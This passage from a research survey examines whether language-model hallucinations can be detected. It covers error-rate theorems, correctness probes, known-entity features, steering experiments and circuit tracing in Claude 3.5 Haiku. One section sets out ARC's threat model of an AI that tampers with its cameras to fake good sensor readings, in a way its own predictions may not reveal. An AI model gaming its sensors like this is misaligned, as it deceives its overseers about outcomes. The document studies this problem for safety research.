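That share estimates how much a sample has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if half of all posts about lunch report a fact that appears nowhere else, the chance that a new post describes a lunch missing from the training data is about 50%. A calibrated model has to give that probability to unseen lunches, and nearly all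 the unseen lunches it could describe never happened. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result in these terms, with the hallucination rate roughly equal to the probability of unseen facts, and adds further lower bounds.

The theorem does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or the titles of published articles, which tend to appear many times. Kalai and Vempala also warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They considered the theorem consistent with experiments in which researchers identified hallucinations from a model's internal values, its token probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions. In their view, even an ideal predictor would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text accurately.

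### From classifying statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalized this result by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. The judging task uses an even mix of valid statements, drawn in proportion to their frequency in training text, and errors, drawn uniformly at random from E. The model serves as the judge, accepting a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise.

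Write m for the share of the mix that it misjudges. Then

share of generated statements that are errors ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cutoff and the share of training text that does. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after initial training, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss simply by rescaling its probabilities.

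The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. Each error that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mix, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Suppose the valid statements that the judge rejects make up a share r of the training text, and so r/2 of the mix. A calibrated model also puts about r of its own probability below the cutoff. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Errors make up the rest, which is at least r − |V|/|E| − δ.

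With questions added, the bound for patternless facts depends on the singleton rate s, the share of the N training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. With at least 99% probability,

share of errors ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates each. Suppose s is 0.20 and N is one billion. The second term is about 0.0055 and the third about 0.0050, so the model errs on at least 0.19 − δ of its responses, or about 19% if it is well calibrated. With only 10,000 training examples the third term would be about 0.90, and the bound would be worthless.

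These results show that a model will make errors if there are statements it can't tell apart, which is roughly the reverse of the shared-mechanism argument. A reader could accept everything in the paper and still think that a good detector exists.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a calibrated model whose errors are very easy to detect. The model, which the appendix uses to show that the bound is nearly tight, memorizes every birthday in its training data and picks uniformly among the 365 dates for everyone else. Suppose it always answers, and 2,000 of 10,000 questions concern people absent from its training data. It gets about 1,995 of those wrong and five right by luck, which is close to the minimum error rate for a calibrated model. But it gives a probability of 1 to each memorized date and 1/365 to each guess, so a checker who ranks answers by that probability gets an AUROC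 above 0.999. The AUROC is below 1 only because the lucky guesses tie with the wrong ones.

This example partly supports the defender. Among the people missing from the training data, right and wrong dates have the same probability, and no signal computed from the training data could separate them. The same-signal premise is true within this group but false across all the answers, as it was for the familiar people in the earlier birthplace example.

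The bound also offers some support for separation, because it implies that m is at most half the sum of the error share, |V|/|E| and δ. If a model errs on 4% of its output, |V|/|E| is 0.005 and δ is 0.01, the model misjudges less than 3% of the mix. This support is weaker than it looks because the errors in the mix are chosen at random, while a checker has to deal with the errors the model actually generated, which tend to be ones it gave a high probability.

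Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound for models that are too limited for a task. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous two. It might have to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete two equally common sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The previous two words are "out of" in both, so the model must be wrong at least half the time. The right and wrong completions come from the same calculation on the same input, but anyone who reads the first word of the sentence can spot every error.

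Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the initial training on text. A system that answered from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would not be calibrated in the required sense, but that would matter to few users. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after later training largely because tests reward guessing over abstaining.

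### When the model runs out of memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) comes closer to proving what a defender of the shared-mechanism argument needs. Guo and Li remove the problem of unseen facts by assuming that the training data contained every fact and that every other statement counts as false. The facts are random, like phone numbers, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber them. A model with unlimited memory could then be right about everything. Guo and Li ask how the best possible model with limited memory behaves when it must give each statement a confidence score and is scored by log loss, a standard penalty for confidence in the wrong direction.

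When memory is limited, the best strategy gives every fact the same high confidence, gives some falsehoods that same confidence, and gives all other falsehoods zero. Accepting a few falsehoods saves memory. To accept every fact and only a fraction ε of the falsehoods, a system needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is about 10 bits for one falsehood in a thousand, and each further halving of ε adds one bit per fact.

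Among the statements that such a model would assert with confidence, facts and falsehoods have the same score, so the total variation distance T is zero for that signal and the same-signal premise is true. Hidden states can't help either if the model uses its memory optimally, because a second score that separated the accepted falsehoods from the facts would require the weights to hold more information about the facts than they do. Guo and Li similarly note that any processing applied after training can trade false alarms against missed facts but can't improve the trade-off between errors and memory.

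In this case, the conclusion of the shared-mechanism argument holds for every internal signal, but it holds because memory is scarce. The theorem covers any device with the same amount of memory, even one with separate machinery for different kinds of statement. A model that worked the same way but had more memory would make fewer of these errors. Guo and Li note that looking things up in an external database removes the constraint.

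How closely real models resemble the ideal one has to be tested. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models tuned on made-up identifiers and real book numbers (ISBNs). But in the theory, all facts are interchangeable, while in real training text some people appear thousands of times and others once. These differences in frequency can give real models signals, such as familiarity, that the ideal model lacks.

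### Different mechanisms with the same result

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, considered the opposite case, in which two outcomes look alike but arise from clearly different mechanisms. He asked whether a checker can always tell which mechanism was at work without an unreasonable amount of computation. If it can, evidence of separate mechanisms would be enough to guarantee that the outcomes can be separated. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores the question through a test for prime numbers.

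The Fermat test takes a number n, picks a random smaller number a, raises a to the power n, and divides by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes for every a, and most composite numbers fail within a few tries. A few composites, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. A Carmichael number n has no repeated prime factor, and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. The second condition alone is not enough, since 9 meets it and fails the test. The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, and 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

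So primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons, and the verdict is the same. The working can still differ. A standard way to compute 2⁵⁶¹ is to square repeatedly, multiplying by an extra 2 where needed, and the last few steps look like this:

| Power of 2 | Remainder after dividing by 561 |
|---|---|
| 35 | 263 |
| 70 | 166 |
| 140 | 67 |
| 280 | 1 |
| 561 | 2 |

The last line is a pass. The 560th power, which is the square of the 280th, also leaves 1, as it would if 561 were prime. But 67 squared leaves 1 too, so 561 divides 67² − 1, which equals 66 × 68. A prime that divides a product must divide one of the two factors. Since 561 is larger than both, it divides neither and can't be prime. For a prime n, the only remainders whose square leaves 1 are 1 and n − 1. With 13, for instance, the third, sixth and twelfth powers of 2 leave 8, 12 and 1, and 12 is n − 1.

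The Rabin–Miller test looks for this kind of square root, and with a randomly chosen a, it identifies any composite number with reasonably high probability. The intermediate steps of the calculation therefore contain evidence that 561 is composite, even though the final answer does not. People used the Fermat test for a long time before they had a better one, which according to ARC came only in the 1970s.

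Christiano worries about AI systems that choose actions by predicting what sensors will show. Suppose a system's cameras usually show smiling faces when people are happy, but would also show them if someone tampered with the cameras to display a convincing fake. A happy person corresponds to a prime, tampering to a Carmichael number, and a smiling face on camera to passing the Fermat test. A system that searches for actions with good predicted sensor readings might find one that tampers with the cameras, and its predictions might contain no usable sign that distinguishes tampering from people being happy.

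Rare exceptions matter much more in a search. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes for every a is almost certainly prime. But if someone asks for a number above 5 that ends in 5 and passes, the only answers in that range are the Carmichael numbers 1105 and 2465. A demanding goal could likewise rule out most of the honest ways to get a good reading and leave those that involve tampering.

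Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that known efficient methods fail to tell apart, and even primality turned out to have good tests. He still doubted that no such pair exists, because the claim would cover every possible computation and counterexamples are hard to look for without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms". His personal guess was that there is about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering, which he thought high enough to keep the question a priority.

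Researchers have made little progress on the question since. In a later overview of its research, ARC reports that nobody has formulated a well-defined mathematical conjecture for the related hope of detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons. ARC has mostly set this work aside while it studies how to estimate a model's behavior from its weights.

The overview also gives a cryptographic reason for pessimism. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs are equally long and behave the same, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart, even if the originals work in completely different ways. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC hopes to record structure as it forms during training. Ordinary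 training may never produce anything so well hidden. Still, someone who proved that a model's good and bad outputs came from different mechanisms would also need a signal that shows the difference and a practical way to read it.

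## Reading errors from hidden states with probes

If a probe ranks false answers above true ones more often than chance on answers it was not trained on, the same-signal premise is false for those hidden states and answers. Probes have performed better than chance on many models and tasks. Researchers disagree more about whether this success depends on hidden states at all and which property the probes detect.

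### Training and testing a correctness probe

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) uses a fairly typical method to train probes on questions about company accounts. The questions come from FinQA and TAT-QA, two collections drawn from real financial filings. For each question, a language model gets an excerpt with a table, reasons step by step, and gives a number as its answer.

A program first labels each answer by comparing the model's number with the reference answer. It marks the answer correct if the two are within 2% of each other, allowing for differences in units such as 0.12 for 12%. Wang estimates that 4–6% of the labels are wrong, so even a perfect detector would appear to make mistakes.

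The next step is to choose a layer and word position, because the probe takes a single list of numbers and a 200-token answer from a 36-layer model has 7,200 hidden states. Wang uses the layer two-thirds of the way through the network and averages its hidden states over every token of the answer. Other researchers use the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or the tokens that contain the answer itself. Wang fixed the layer in advance, because trying every layer and reporting the best result on the test answers would overstate the probe's performance.

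The fitting is ordinary logistic regression. Let yᵢ be 1 if answer i is false and 0 if it is true, and let sᵢ be the probe's score for that answer, between 0 and 1. The software looks for the weights w and offset b that minimize

−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

A false answer that scores 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, while one that scores 0.1 adds about 2.30. The last term penalizes large weights. It matters because a hidden state in these models has around 4,000 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can nearly always fit 3,000 answers perfectly, even if the labels are random.

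For the same reason, Wang scores the probe only on answers it didn't train on. Wang splits the questions into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every answer has a score. All questions about the same filing go into the same part. Splitting them at random inflated the AUROC by up to 0.03, because the probe had an unfair advantage on filings it had already seen.

Wang also ran two controls. Shuffling the labels brought the AUROC down to about 0.5, as expected. In a pilot with 800 questions, fitting the same kind of probe to a copy of one model with random weights still gave 0.625. An untrained network has learned nothing about finance, but its hidden states vary with the text, so a probe can use surface features that tend to accompany errors. A probe therefore has to score well above 0.63 on these questions to provide much evidence about what the model has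 learned. But even 0.625 is a problem for the shared-mechanism argument, since surface features can also help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

### Early results

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states for sentences on five topics and tested it on the sixth. It classified 71% to 83% of sentences correctly on average, depending on the model, where guessing would give about 50%. One of the models got only about 54% right when it was shown a few labeled examples and asked whether each new sentence was true. The experiments tested whether false sentences could be detected, and a false sentence is not necessarily a lie.

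Most of these were sentences the model read rather than wrote. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, also used prewritten answers. They gave Llama 2 models the same question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the right answer tended to shift the final hidden state further.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that models wrote freely. Probes detected errors best at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model on trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to those tokens raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. Across two models and three kinds of task, probes at the answer tokens scored between 0.83 and 0.95. But a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than the model's output probabilities,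 unless the two tasks needed similar skills. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several task-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one. Detection was weak for errors that a model repeats consistently, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

### Errors that the model repeats

Asking a model the same question again won't catch errors it makes consistently. Wang studied these errors by sampling eight more answers to each question and calling the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, 15–23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

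Agreement is useless as a signal within this group, because every answer has the same value. The rivals to the probe were signals from the model's output. Some used the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For another, the model saw its own question and answer and had to judge the answer True or False, and the score compared the probabilities of those two words. The AUROCs for confident FinQA answers were:

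| Model | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

Across both benchmarks, the probe over the answer scored 0.68–0.77 and the best output signal scored 0.55–0.63. The TAT-QA results are uncertain because each model had only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers there, and two of the probe's three leads could be due to chance.

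On FinQA, a probe that reads only the question and its document achieves most of the performance of one that also reads the model's answer. Much of the signal must therefore reflect the kind of question the model faces, with relatively little depending on the number it then writes.

The probes also transferred badly between benchmarks. Training on one and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe usually did worse than the output signals on the new task. Using such a probe therefore requires labeled errors from the target task.

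Suppose a firm gets 1,000 FinQA answers from Qwen3-8B, of which about 300 are wrong, and has time to check 200. Checking the 200 that the probe ranks as most suspect would catch 45% of the errors, or about 135. Ranking by the model's True-or-False judgment would catch 37%, and picking at random would catch 20%. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe caught 44%, compared with 38% for a trained combination of the output signals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe and that combination both caught 38%. The probe is a decent way to choose which answers to review, but the reviewer would still miss more than half the errors.

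### A small model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where the same-signal premise is exactly true for one signal and false for others. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, such as a negation or a swap of two items. The model output YES for all 1,200.

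Half of those answers are right, but all of them are "YES", so a checker that sees only the answers can't beat chance. But a probe trained on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested on the remaining one had an AUROC of 0.964.

Most of that signal turned out to be available without a probe. Recall that the model computes a raw score z for every token. The margin is

m = z(YES) − z(NO)

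and the model answers YES whenever m is above zero. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887. It was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones in most pairs, but it was above zero on every item, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The ranking is perfect, yet the model says YES to all four. Moving the cutoff from 0 to 3.5 would fix every error.

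Villuri and colleagues tried that repair on the real model. They fitted a single cutoff on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cutoff worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the candidates were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, bringing the average margin to about zero and accuracy to about 82%, while the margin still ranked the items in a broadly similar order.

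They use the comparison between margin and probe to distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Case | Output margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Separates | Separates | A different cutoff |
| Concealed | Near chance | Separates | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Something outside the model |

"Concealed" here means only that the signal doesn't reach the output scores, not that the model intends to hide it. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was mainly miscalibrated, with a modest concealed part, the gap between 0.887 for the margin and 0.964 for the probe. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so hardly anything was concealed. The claim that models "know more than they show" is true of this task, but nearly all of the difference could be recovered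 from the output scores.

A task about an ant on a grid illustrated the absent case. The model read a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and judged whether a stated position was where the ant ended up. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other ants, so a position alone could not reveal whether it was wrong. The model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, close to what the shared-mechanism argument would lead one to expect. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

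The same weights produced the same word in the logic task and in the maze, so the shared mechanism can't explain why one set of errors was easy to separate and the other almost impossible. A better explanation is that the model partly worked out the logic but couldn't keep track of the longer paths. A short program that adds up the moves would catch every error. (A more complicated probe might also have found something that a linear one missed.)

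Even in the logic task, the probe relied partly on cues other than validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817 at separating valid from invalid conclusions, presumably because many of the edited sentences were less plausible. The premises mattered most when an edit swapped who did what but kept the same words. On those edits, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

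The results were very different when models had to write the conclusions themselves. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. For a 4-billion-parameter model with carefully checked labels, the features scored 0.95 or higher and the probe about 0.82 to 0.84. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text. Crude labels based on keyword overlap had also made the probes look better than they were, because those labels partly reflect how an answer looks.

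This weakens one interpretation of the financial results. Wang compared probes with output probabilities and self-assessments, but not with a program that examines the written reasoning. The probe's better performance shows that errors can be separated from correct answers even when the usual confidence signals are poor, but a careful reader of the text might have found the same errors.

### Invented names in long answers

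Long answers mix true and false details, so one score for the whole answer is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model produces it. They asked models for detailed answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each one and labeled it as supported or not.

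On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected invented details with an AUROC of 0.87. Training that also made small adjustments to the model's own weights raised this to 0.90, though the model being checked is then not quite the original. Semantic entropy, which draws several answers, groups them by meaning, and treats an answer as suspect if the meanings vary a lot, had an AUROC of 0.71. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented ones, and the probe used with the adjusted model caught 72%.

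Simpler signals did well on short trivia answers. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the spread of the token probabilities scored 0.94, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92.

The labels are a weak point, because the labeling system found 81% of the errors that the researchers planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. But the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems without being trained on mathematics, so they seem to respond to something broader than made-up names. On these problems, the linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.86.

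Obeso and colleagues also had one model read text written by another and fitted the probe to the reader's hidden states. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model read its own text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for answers that are supposed to stay within a supplied document. Its probes work without the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, and leaving a particular writer's answers out of the training data lowered AUROC by about 0.02.

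The second step of the shared-mechanism argument, that every signal comes from the generating process, is false for a checker like this. The reader has its own weights and may have learned facts that the writer didn't. Its success also suggests that much of what these probes detect is a mismatch between the text and what a trained model has learned, rather than a trace of the process that generated the text.

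### Truth, difficulty and familiarity

A probe can predict a model's errors by recognizing hard problems, or topics that the model saw little of in training. Similarly, a teacher can often predict when a student will answer wrongly from the difficulty of the problem, without looking at the student's work.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, tested Llama 2 on requests about news stories from 2020, which it had probably seen, and from 2024, which it could not have seen. A small network reading the hidden state at the end of each request told the two groups apart with about 80% accuracy. The same method predicted hallucination with 84% accuracy on average over 15 kinds of task. It made these predictions before the model had written anything, so they cannot have been based on any particular statement in the answer. A version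 trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering, which is worse than random guessing.

A probe might predict errors from the wording of the question alone, without using what the model has learned about the topic. Many test sets combine easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends, so a probe can do well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Kazei then compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, year and subject.

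For Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on two collections of trivia questions, and about 81% of the probe's advantage over always guessing the more common label remained when it was applied to a different collection. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results to the smaller one. Kazei points to a possible cause, which is that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the Qwen3 report describes no such step. Because the models differ this much, a result for one is poor evidence about another.

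The best way to rule out question difficulty as the explanation is to compare two answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, and only answers in which the model had not yet stated a conclusion were included. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But on another 1,164 puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe.

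The probe detected something about the course of the reasoning, beyond the difficulty of the puzzle. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, it ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, whereas difficulty alone would have given chance performance. It did about equally well on the second set of puzzles. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well on that set, so much of the information was in the visible text. Kirin could not establish the within-question result on school mathematics problems or on another version of the model.

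Orgad and colleagues had made a similar comparison by sampling 30 answers to each question and using a probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model did not tend to give the right answer. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the gain, since the probe was used to choose among answers to the same question.

The way researchers build a test set can create a difference too. *PARALLAX* (2026) examined six widely used collections and found that in four of them, feeding a model prewritten answers, instead of letting it generate its own, inflated AUROC by up to 0.43. With that corrected, most established detectors fell to near chance. Probes trained on labeled hidden states did better, scoring 0.91 on one collection, but on RAGTruth, a harder one, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

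A probe that detects only difficulty or familiarity still makes the same-signal premise false, as in the earlier birthplace example. It is less useful than a probe that detects truth, because it will flag correct answers to hard questions and miss mistakes on easy ones.

### Whether the model uses the signal

A correlation between hidden states and errors doesn't show that the model's output depends on the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) found a very strong signal that seemed to have little connection to what the model did next. The study took 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. In all five model setups, a probe distinguished altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for kinds of error missing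 from the probe's training data.

The same probe scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. The models' stated confidence was no better a predictor. It clustered at two extreme values, and answers at both were wrong about equally often. Hidden states may still contain information about failure, since the researchers had trained the probe to detect the planted error, and a probe trained on the final outcome might have done better.

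Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the altered step. The probe then flagged 32–39% of problems, down from 96–100%, but accuracy didn't improve to match, because redoing the step spoiled nearly as many correct answers as it rescued. This suggests that the planted error often wasn't what made the final answer wrong. The models solved only 23–31% of the unaltered problems in the standard setups, so they could still fail in many other ways after one error was removed.

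*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of a model failing to use information it has. Each prompt gives a value for one key, hundreds of tokens of filler, and a value for a second key, then asks for the first value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong value. On those trials, a linear probe recovered the right value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model answered none of 400 trials correctly, but it answered 399 correctly when the right value was repeated close to the question.

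This fits the weaker reading of Marcus's claim, that a usable difference between true and false exists inside the model but doesn't determine the next token. The case is slightly easy because the right value was in the prompt, and the results may differ for facts the model has to recall from training.

Kirin tried to use the correctness signal by pushing hidden states along directions taken from probes, and by giving the model extra passes through its layers on questions that the probe classified as hard. None of these attempts improved the answers. The failures don't prove that the model doesn't use the signal, because the changes may have been too small or in the wrong place. Goel and colleagues likewise claim only that the information can be read from the hidden states, and say that showing it has any effect would require changing those states and checking how the output responds.

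## Known-entity features and what happens when they are changed

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states by changing those states and seeing what it writes. Some of the most detailed experiments concern features that respond to whether a model recognizes a name. If such a feature helps determine whether the model answers or declines, the single process behind its outputs includes a step that goes differently for questions it can answer and questions it can't.

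### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few standard parts. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, a hidden state is a list of 2,304 numbers. Single entries rarely mean much, because the model appears to spread each concept over many of them. The autoencoder has a much larger stock of directions, each of which is also a list of 2,304 numbers, and it approximates a hidden state x as

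x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here dⱼ is a direction, aⱼ is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a fixed offset. The autoencoder computes each aⱼ as a weighted sum of the entries of x, much as a probe does, and sets it to zero if the sum is below a threshold. Training minimizes

‖x − approximation‖² + λ × (number of aⱼ above zero)

The first term penalizes a poor approximation and the second penalizes using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. A direction and its strength make up a feature, which is active when the strength is above zero. Researchers work out what a feature responds to after training, by examining the text on which it is active, rather than specifying the concepts in advance.

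### Names that a model has facts about

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched for features that respond to familiar names in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They took the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

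These labels are rough, since a model can guess a fact correctly or happen to miss the few facts tested. They also don't show whether the model is right about any particular fact. The database supplied up to six kinds of fact about a film, so a film could count as known even if the model was wrong about four of them.

Ferrando and colleagues compared how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active on 70% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.6, and the total variation distance T between the two groups would be at least 0.6. They wanted features that worked for every kind of name, so they ranked features by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. The highest-ranked features were in the model's middle layers.

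The top known-entity feature was active on names such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active 53% of the time and the known-entity feature 6% of the time. Similar features in Llama 3.1 8B were active 76% and 13% of the time.

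In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later measured how well the two Gemma features separate known from unknown names. On 800 names that Ferrando and colleagues had held out for testing, the AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity feature. The labels come from the model's own mistakes, so these features carry information about where it makes errors. The same-signal premise is therefore false for the model's hidden states on this mix of names.

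Familiar names are also easier to predict word by word, so the features might have been responding only to predictable text. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web pages and found almost no correlation between the features and the token's probability, at most 0.07 in any model.

### Steering toward declining and toward answering

To test whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues used steering:

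new x = x + α · d

The researchers added an unknown-entity or known-entity direction d to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. They multiplied d by a factor α between 400 and 550, which made the addition about twice as large as the hidden state. The autoencoder came from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but they steered the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions.

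On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline nearly every time. It also made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made declining slightly less common. In one case, the model normally declined to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer with this direction added. Ten random features, added at the same strength, served as a comparison.

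The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce how often the model declined to answer. The effect also depends on the steering strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B said the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin, Germany. At a strength of 200, it declined to answer. At 500, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths its text began to lose coherence.

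Ferrando and colleagues also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model then declined to answer far less often. This is better evidence that the model relies on the direction, because the edit blocks the direction instead of adding a very large amount of it.

They also found a likely mechanism for the effect. Attention heads are parts of the model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a few of them retrieve facts about a name. Those heads give more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced that weight even for known names, which should make the facts harder to retrieve.

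### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model than Gemma 2 2B. It uses the method from *Circuit Tracing*, in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable component to imitate parts of a model, then traced which of the component's features activate or suppress others on a given prompt.

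By default, a group of "can't answer" features in Haiku is active when a user asks a question and pushes the model toward replying that it lacks the information. Recognizing a familiar name activates known-entity features, which suppress that group. Haiku therefore answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, because it doesn't recognize the name and the "can't answer" features stay active.

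The researchers tested this by activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. Haiku then answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" or "unknown name" features had the same effect. The answer was false and as fluent as the one about Jordan, but a checker who could see the features would have noticed a large difference before Haiku wrote its first word.

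The same failure can occur without any intervention. Anthropic found that a known-entity feature can activate when Haiku recognizes a name but has no other facts about the person. The feature then suppresses the default, and the model makes up something plausible. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one in his field that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

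This example gives evidence both for and against the shared-mechanism argument. The false answer came through the same open gate as a true one, so checking only whether the gate was open would have missed the error. Measuring how far it was open might have caught it, but we can't tell from one example how often that would work.

The account is also incomplete. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal values, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

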